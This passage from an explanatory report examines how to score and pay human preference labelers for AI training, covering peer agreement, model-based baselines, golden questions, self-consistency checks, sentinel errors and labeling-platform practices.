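Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a rule with this kind of baseline. Their concern was workers who let a language model do the labeling. The buyer asks a language model to label the same questions, and the rule scores each worker by

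match with a peer on one question − match with that peer's answer on another question that the model labeled the same way.

Both questions come from the current batch, so the baseline changes with the workers' behavior. A buyer could use a reward model's predictions in the same role. In the running example with the responses shuffled, honest readers would average 0.08, and labelers who all picked the longer response would score zero. Ordinary correlated agreement would give those labelers 0.5.

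The researchers tested the rule on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each labeled by two ordinary workers and two experts. They replaced some of the labelers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random, or gave the most common label on 90% of questions. For each rule, the table shows the chance that a real labeler outscored a simulated cheater. It gives the average over many mixtures of cheaters and the level that the chance fell below in the worst tenth of mixtures.

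| Scoring rule | Average | Worst tenth of mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | below 0.40 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | below 0.43 |
| Agreement relative to the model's labels | 0.85 | below 0.77 |

A figure below 0.5 means cheaters tended to outscore the people who had done the work. For most combinations of dataset and model, model labels for half the questions were enough to beat correlated agreement.

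This is the best evidence for any of the designs in this section, though the cheaters were simulated and nobody's pay depended on the score. The cheaters also used the same model as the buyer. When the two models differed, the baseline often failed to remove a strong correlation between the copied labels and human labels. The proof for realistic data covers only labelers who, on each question, either read honestly or don't read at all, so someone who reads and then blends her conclusion with a model's answer might still gain. The experiment used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, and a labeler who copies a newer one may be harder to tell from a careful reader.

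A related method scores written comments. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, score a review by how much more it helps a language model predict another person's review than a synopsis of the item does. If the synopsis is a scientific paper's abstract, a review that only restates it scores low. On reviews from a machine learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Subtracting the synopsis's contribution widened the gap between human and machine reviews. A buyer who asks labelers to explain their choices could score the explanations this way, but the labelers would have to write more.

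### What happens as the model learns

A labeler who sees her points after every pair can learn the model's predictions from them. With a and b both at 1 and divergence as the second term, an A on an 80% pair earns 1.085 points if it matches and 0.085 if it doesn't. On a 95% pair it earns 1.022 or 0.022. She can work out her peer's answer from the whole number and the model's confidence from the decimals. After a few hundred pairs she may recognize which kinds of response the model favors, and can then choose the answer that earns more points. Showing only a total for each batch would slow this learning.

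Even feedback meant to help can change what people report. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, conclude that the ESP Game's off-limits words bias how people play.

A labeler who has learned to imitate the model also stops adding new information. In *Proper Dataset Valuation*, Chen and colleagues point out that data generated by a model contains no information beyond what was in the model's training data. If a labeler only guesses what the model would predict, the developer is paying to train the model on its own output.

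The second term also loses influence as labels accumulate, because repeated labels move the model less and less while agreement points don't shrink in the same way. When several readers in turn write A on an 80% pair, the first moves the model by 0.085 bits, the second by 0.033 and the third by 0.012. Robertson and colleagues measured a milder decline in the ESP Game, where the first word players agreed on for a picture carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth 7.5.

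The first label also changes which weights keep the second labeler honest. After one A, the model gives A a 92.3% chance. If the second labeler knows about that A, b/a must be between 3.87 and 6.11 to keep her honest. The first labeler's range ends almost exactly where this one starts, so no fixed weights keep both of them honest on the same pair.

A more serious problem arises when a model trained on one round of labels scores the next. Suppose three labelers write A on an 80% pair without reading it, and the developer still assumes they are right 75% of the time. The model's probability for A rises to 92.3%, then 97.3%, then 99.1%, although A is still better in only 80% of such pairs. If the next labeler reads carefully, knows the true share, and has an honest peer, the combined score rewards her for honest reports only when b is between about 5.7 and 33 times a. Weights that worked at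 the start therefore no longer reward her for reporting B.

Honest disagreement among careful annotators can produce a similar error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar differences in reward for pairs that annotators disagreed about and pairs they agreed about, even when trained on every annotator's label. Such a model might give A a 95% chance of being preferred on a pair where people split 60 to 40.

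If that prediction is the fixed baseline for agreement, a B earns 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 points on average and an A loses 0.35. This gives everyone a reason to write B, including the majority who prefer A. Using a fall in entropy as the second term would push people toward A instead. Re-estimating the baseline from the current labels removes the pressure in either direction, but both answers then earn zero, so nobody earns points for reading the responses.

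### Choosing pairs by uncertainty and paying for agreement

The buyer can keep the two scores separate, using the model's uncertainty to choose which pairs people label and agreement with the group to set their pay. A pair's value to the model then has no direct effect on what the labeler earns.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' scheme for numerical estimates partly makes this separation, but the model still helps set pay because precision is measured against it. They also assign items by estimated precision, while still giving some to annotators with short records so that someone who scores well early doesn't get all the work.

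*Information Gathering with Peers* (Radanovic, Singla and colleagues, 2017) separates the two scores more cleanly. In its example, a buyer with a limited budget wants readings from privately owned air-quality sensors across a city. The buyer chooses the most informative set of sensors, measured for instance by information gain, and pays each owner by comparing her report with a peer's. Each chosen sensor must have a chosen peer whose readings are related closely enough to its own that honest reporting earns at least a fixed minimum.

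The two aims conflict because sensors that are far apart give the buyer more information, but sensors that are close together make better peers. Radanovic and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal set is computationally hard in general. Their practical method adds sensors in pairs, each time choosing the pair that provides the most information for its cost. In their experiments, a higher minimum payment left fewer suitable peers, and the buyer learned less.

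Scoring a preference labeler against a peer requires a second label on the same pair. If labelers are right 75% of the time, two labels on the same even pair provide 0.332 bits in total, compared with 0.377 bits for two labels on different even pairs. The buyer therefore gives up about 12% of the information to be able to score both people, which seems reasonable.

Choosing pairs the model is uncertain about also makes agreement a better score. When the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, plain agreement rewards honesty in any labeler who reads them and judges more accurately than chance. Correlated agreement also rewards labelers most for reading the responses when the odds are even.

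That reward shrinks if the pairs are also hard for people. When readers are right only 60% of the time, an honest labeler's average on an even pair drops from 0.125 to 0.02. A labeler who gets many such pairs would look careless next to a colleague with easier ones, so the buyer should compare labelers who worked on similar pairs.

Labelers can still score well by sharing a shortcut, and choosing uncertain pairs weakens one defense against this. Subtracting the model's prediction as a baseline helps when that prediction reflects the shared habit. But on a pair the model rates as even, it may favor one response for its length and the other for its accuracy, so its overall prediction doesn't show which is longer. Labelers who all pick the longer response would then match every time, while the baseline would subtract only half a point. To remove that reward, the buyer would again have to sort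 the two responses in each pair by length before calculating the score.

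## Turning points into pay and effort

Under correlated agreement in the running example, an honest reader averages 0.08 points a pair and someone who always writes A averages zero. At a dollar a point, an honest reader earns $8 on average for reading a hundred pairs of long responses. Few people would do hours of careful work for that, so the buyer has to find a rate at which the extra points are worth the effort. Luck complicates this, because two labelers who work equally hard can get quite different scores.

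A higher rate can also make a shortcut more attractive. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) discusses students who grade one another's work and check only the grammar. Checking only the grammar takes much less effort and produces good agreement, so a scheme based on agreement can pay more for worse information.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for effort that the principal can't observe. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to preference labels. In their model, the labeler chooses a commitment level η between 0 and 1, which is the share of pairs she reads carefully. She flips a coin on the rest. The buyer checks n of her pairs, and she passes each check with probability

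P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how informative the check is. If c is 1, a fully committed labeler always passes and one who only flips coins passes half the time. If c is 0, they both pass half the time and the check is useless.

The buyer announces a payment rule, and the labeler chooses the commitment level η that suits her best or turns the job down. She is risk-averse, so she prefers a guaranteed $100 to a gamble that averages $100. Ideally, the buyer would see η directly and pay a fixed sum for an agreed level. In practice the buyer does somewhat worse, because the results of the checks depend partly on luck and the labeler wants compensation for that risk.

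Liu and colleagues calculate how fast this loss shrinks under two simple rules. A threshold bonus pays extra if the labeler passes enough checks. Linear pay rises by the same amount with every pass. The loss is proportional to

1 / √(n × log n) for a threshold bonus, and 1 / n for linear pay.

A buyer using linear pay must double the number of checks to halve the loss. A buyer using a threshold bonus who already makes 100 checks needs more than three times as many to do the same. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other rule shrinks the loss faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks.

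Linear pay improves quickly as the number of checks grows because the share of passes gets steadier. A threshold bonus improves slowly because the labeler adjusts her effort. If she is well above the cutoff, she skips some reading because she is unlikely to lose the bonus. She stops cutting back when she is close enough to the cutoff that bad luck sometimes makes her miss the bonus. Extra checks let her move closer to the cutoff, which cancels much of their benefit.

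This result depends on the labeler being able to reduce her effort slightly. If she could only choose between, say, careful and careless work, the loss under a threshold bonus would fall exponentially with n, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023. The result also depends on her attitude to risk. If she cared only about average pay and the buyer could charge her for bad results, a single check would be enough.

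### A case with ten checks

The formulas describe what happens as n grows, but a buyer may be able to afford only ten checks per labeler. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a payment w gives the labeler utility 1 − e^(−w), and a commitment level of η reduces her utility by 0.18η². Her commitment is worth η^0.8 / 2 to the buyer, c is 0.98, and she has no other offer. The ideal commitment level is then 94%. The table shows what it would cost to get that level from her, calculated from these formulas and scaled so that the ideal payment for a batch is $100.

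| | Threshold bonus | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with 10 checks | $110 for at least 9 passes, otherwise she owes $57 | $45.54 per pass, minus $338 |
| Average pay with 10 checks | $101.30 | $100.67 |
| Average pay with 100 checks | $100.47 | $100.07 |

Linear pay is cheaper, and its advantage grows with the number of checks, as the theory predicts. But even with ten checks and a crude bonus, the buyer pays only about 1% more than the ideal.

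The more serious problem is that both rules sometimes leave the labeler owing money. Under linear pay she owes $19 if she passes seven of the ten checks, and no labeling company could realistically collect it. If the buyer can't charge her, the nine-out-of-ten rule has to pay $187 for passing and nothing for failing, which raises average pay to $177 for the same work. Without charges, linear pay can't produce 94% commitment at any pay rate. It reaches at most about 65%, because in this example each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. If labelers have other jobs to go to, the buyer has to offer a good wage anyway and can deduct the penalty from it.

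### What to check

A check's value depends on the gap in performance between committed and careless labelers. If an expert labels the same pair, c depends on how clear the choice is. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A and the expert, like anyone else, picks A with probability 0.75. Then c is only 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and a fully committed labeler matches the expert 62.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues propose showing the labeler some pairs twice and checking whether she gives the same answer. Each self-consistency check requires one extra label and no expert time. It is also fair to labelers who sincerely hold minority preferences, since someone who really prefers detailed responses should prefer them both times. Test questions with known answers, usually called golden questions, are a third option.

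The next table gives the pass rates of a labeler who reads every pair and one who reads 80% of them. The last column shows roughly how many checks it takes to tell them apart if the chance of failing the first and the chance of passing the second can add up to at most 10%.

| Check | Reads every pair | Reads 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer, when people split 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | 4,100 |
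| Same pair twice, 1% change their answer | 99% | 89.2% | 50 |
| Same pair twice, 32% change their answer | 68% | 64.4% | 1,900 |
| Golden question that 95% of readers get right | 95% | 86% | 110 |

The expert figure is much larger than the 100 to 500 labels that Liu and colleagues found for most of their real datasets. Their range is a lower limit for an ideal test, run with knowledge of how people split on every pair. The figures in the table are for a buyer who only counts agreements.

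Self-consistency looks far better than expert checks if careful people nearly always repeat their answers. Liu and colleagues assume in their main calculations that they change 1% of their answers, and try rates up to 10%. Real labelers may be much less consistent. At the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the advantage over expert checks falls from about 80:1 to about 2:1. People would probably be more consistent within a single session, but they would also be more likely to remember their first answer and repeat it without reading.

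Using real preference datasets and simulated labelers, Liu and colleagues found that self-consistency checks beat even the ideal expert test over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness in which most choices are close. On Skywork's data, where one response is usually clearly better, the two checks gave the buyer similar results.

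Those simulated labelers chose at random whenever they didn't read the responses, which is easy to catch by showing the same pair again. Repeating a pair doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer response, because she will agree with herself every time. Swapping the order of the responses catches people who always choose the one on the left, but it doesn't change which response is longer. So a buyer who relies on self-consistency alone will also pay people who choose by a fixed habit.

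### Golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good test question needs a nearly certain answer and should look like the ordinary work. If careful people disagree about the answer, a wrong response is weak evidence of low effort. Labelers who can easily spot the test questions can concentrate on those and skim the rest.

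To find such questions with little effort, the researchers use an existing reward model and pick the pairs on which its prediction is furthest from 50%. When they took the tenth of pairs the model was most certain about, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. Experts can then remove bad candidates. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, partly because labelers can more easily learn to recognize a small set.

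They tried this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Those who got both golden questions right received a bonus worth half the base payment. Half of the participants saw golden questions that looked like all the others, while the other 45 saw the same questions with a sentence stating which response to select.

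| Golden questions | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

On the seven remaining pairs, the gap in accuracy between good and poor labelers was 11 percentage points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the instructed ones. That fits the theory, but with 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, the four-point difference could easily be chance. Everyone could also earn the bonus, so the experiment tests how well the questions identify careful people, not whether a bonus makes anyone more careful.

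Golden questions selected by a reward model can share its faults. In the running example, a labeler who always picks the longer response would already score 80% on typical test questions, compared with 75% for a careful reader. A reward model that has learned to favor length might select questions on which this labeler would score even higher. The buyer could instead choose equal numbers of questions where the longer response wins and where the shorter one wins, so that this labeler would be right only half the time.

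### Bonuses, cutoffs and leaderboards

How often a careful labeler clearly outscores a careless one depends on the score's sensitivity, which is how much it changes with effort relative to its noise. When each response is equally likely to be better, a careful labeler matches an honest peer 62.5% of the time and a guesser matches that peer 50% of the time. Over 100 pairs, the difference is 2.6 standard deviations. On ten golden questions that careful labelers get right 95% of the time, the difference is 6.5 standard deviations. Peer comparison would need about 640 pairs to be as sensitive as those ten questions.

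*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) makes this kind of comparison systematically by measuring how much expert spot-checking a peer score could replace. In its simulations, peer scores had little value when everyone made little effort, but their value rose quickly as effort increased. Careless peers add noise to everyone's score. If the peers in the example read only 30% of their pairs, a labeler gains only 30% as many extra matches by reading hers. A buyer whose labelers are mostly careless therefore can't expect peer scores to motivate them much and may need golden questions first.

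Zhang and colleagues found threshold bonuses cheaper than linear pay, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. They simulated 50 labelers with 50 tasks each and gave a bonus to those who scored above the 75th percentile of a reference distribution. With the most sensitive scores, the bonus cost less than the best linear scheme, and it saved more when the buyer wanted more effort. But the simulation assumed that labelers didn't mind risk and that the buyer could never charge them.

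Suppose reading 100 even pairs costs a labeler $20 worth of effort and brings her 12.5 extra matches. To make reading worthwhile, linear pay has to be at least $1.60 a match. Since she averages 62.5 matches, the buyer pays her $100, most of it for matches that a guesser would also get. A bonus of about $28.50 for 60 matches or more also makes reading worthwhile, and costs the buyer about $21 on average. But more than a quarter of the people who read every pair will get nothing. Real labelers would want extra pay to accept that risk, and some would quit.

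A cutoff can also favor dishonest answers, even when the score rewards honesty on average. Suppose the peer truth serum's prizes are fixed at 1.54 points for a match on A and 2.86 for a match on B, the rarer answer. Over ten pairs, an honest reader in the running example averages 11.8 points, while someone who always writes B averages 10. But if the buyer pays a bonus only for 17 points or more, the honest reader earns it about 5% of the time, and the person who always writes B earns it 9.5% of the time because that person's scores vary more.

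Low cutoffs reward giving the same answer every time. Under correlated agreement, someone who always writes A scores exactly zero if the rule compares her answers with all of her peer's. An honest reader averages 0.08, but her score varies and can fall below zero. If a platform dropped everyone whose score was negative after 20 pairs, it would lose about one honest reader in five and keep everyone who always writes A.

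Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property than honesty on average, called stochastic dominance. For every cutoff t, it requires

P(an honest labeler scores t or more) ≥ P(a labeler using any other strategy scores t or more),

assuming that the peer is honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more points to fewer, whether the points buy money, a place on a leaderboard or continued access to work.

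One way to get this property is a lottery, which rescales each pair's score to between 0 and 1 and awards a single point with that probability. Under the peer truth serum, a match on B always earns the point and a match on A earns it 54% of the time. An honest reader gets a point on 41% of pairs and someone who always writes B gets one on 35%, so no cutoff favors the constant answer. But the lottery adds noise, so the buyer needs nearly twice as many pairs for the same sensitivity. When there are two possible answers, enforced agreement has the property without a lottery, which is the main reason Zhang and colleagues favor it.

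Leaderboards are cutoffs that depend on other people's scores. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) analyzes a contest between two reviewers with a prize for the higher score, and concludes that effort is worthwhile when

prize × increase in the chance of winning ≥ cost of effort.

On 100 even pairs, a labeler who guesses beats a careful rival about 4% of the time, and one who reads wins half the time. A prize of about $43 would therefore justify $20 worth of effort. The same analysis predicts that under flat pay, only people who don't mind the effort will make it. That is probably too pessimistic, since many people take some pride in their work. In Huang and Fu's experiment, every worker earned five cents, but those who also saw points and a leaderboard produced more good labels than those who didn't.

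Flat pay can mean a fixed fee per pair or an hourly wage. A labeler paid per pair earns the most per hour by skimming. One paid by the hour loses nothing by taking her time, but the wage doesn't give her a reason to concentrate.

### When an AI system suggests the answer

Labeling software increasingly shows the worker a suggested answer from an AI assistant, which she can accept or correct. This saves time when the suggestion is right. It also makes careless work much harder to detect, because a worker who accepts every suggestion produces labels as accurate as the assistant's.

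Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a labeler whose assistant is wrong with probability p. With effort e, she catches a share q(e) of its mistakes, so her labels are correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, a labeler who checks its suggestions perfectly raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the same work raises her accuracy by only one point, so pay based on accuracy has to be much higher to make checking worthwhile. Yin and colleagues prove that a linear payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. More elaborate payment rules might slow the growth, but the required payment still rises without limit as the assistant improves. The proof also covers pay based on spot checks and on agreement with other workers. Agreement is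 especially poor at detecting unchecked work, because two people who accept the same suggestion always match.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier called this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, and that the failures can be expensive. A company may therefore find it hardest to pay its human checkers to stay alert when it needs them most.

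Yin and colleagues address this problem by deliberately showing a wrong suggestion on a small share of tasks, called sentinels, and paying the labeler a bonus if she corrects it. She can't tell which tasks are sentinels without checking, so she has a reason to check them all. Her reward then depends on how often the buyer plants errors rather than on the assistant's own error rate.

The table compares the two kinds of pay for a labeler who catches 80% of the assistant's mistakes. It uses the paper's simplest formulas, which assume that catching a share e of the mistakes costs her e²/2 and that she doesn't mind risk. The table gives pay as a multiple of the cost of her effort.

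| Assistant's error rate | Fixed payment for each correct label | Bonus for corrected sentinels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 2 |
| 1% | 250 | 2 |

If 5% of tasks are sentinels, the bonus has to be 50 times the cost of checking one task, and the labeler collects it on 4% of all tasks. The buyer also has to prepare the sentinels and gets no new information from them.

A method that combined sentinels with careful task selection cut the budget needed for the same precision by about 80% in the paper's experiment on a survey about political messages and by about 70% in its experiment on proteins. Both experiments used simulated workers who responded to incentives exactly as the model assumes, so the savings depend on that assumption.

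Planted mistakes have to look natural. If they are cruder than the assistant's real ones, labelers will learn to catch them and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but are scarce when the assistant is good. If labelers secretly use an assistant of their own, the buyer can't make it fail on command and has to look for tasks it gets wrong, and these may be unlike the rest of the work.

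For preference labels, sentinels work only on pairs with a clear answer, because the buyer has to know that the suggestion is wrong. They can keep a labeler from accepting an obviously worse response. On close calls, where the buyer wants the labeler's own opinion, the buyer can't plant an error, and the labeler may adopt the assistant's taste.

### What labeling platforms do

Public evidence on how platforms pay and remove workers comes largely from workers. It is patchy, and much of it concerns harder tasks than choosing between two responses. Still, the reported rules look more like cutoffs than pay per point.

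*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes how a friend was paid to write math problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem, and the friend earned nothing if the AI model solved it quickly. This is a rough version of paying for both agreement and the model's uncertainty. The payment works like the product of the two scores, since failing either condition means no pay. The rule also puts all the risk on the worker, who could spend an hour on problems that turned out to be too easy. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, at $25.

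Pay can also depend on speed. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a worker on a project for a leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. One worker's account can't establish how common this is. But a labeler who needs longer to read a difficult pair properly risks losing the whole fee, so a strict time limit can cancel out any incentive a quality score gives to read carefully.

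Workers also lose access to platforms. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote an Outlier worker who had little sympathy for people who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about being removed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems facing data workers in the United States. Together, these problems are worse, because a labeler who doesn't know how the platform scores her can't tell whether reading more carefully would protect her job. If she suspects that it compares her with other people, her safest option is to guess what they will say.
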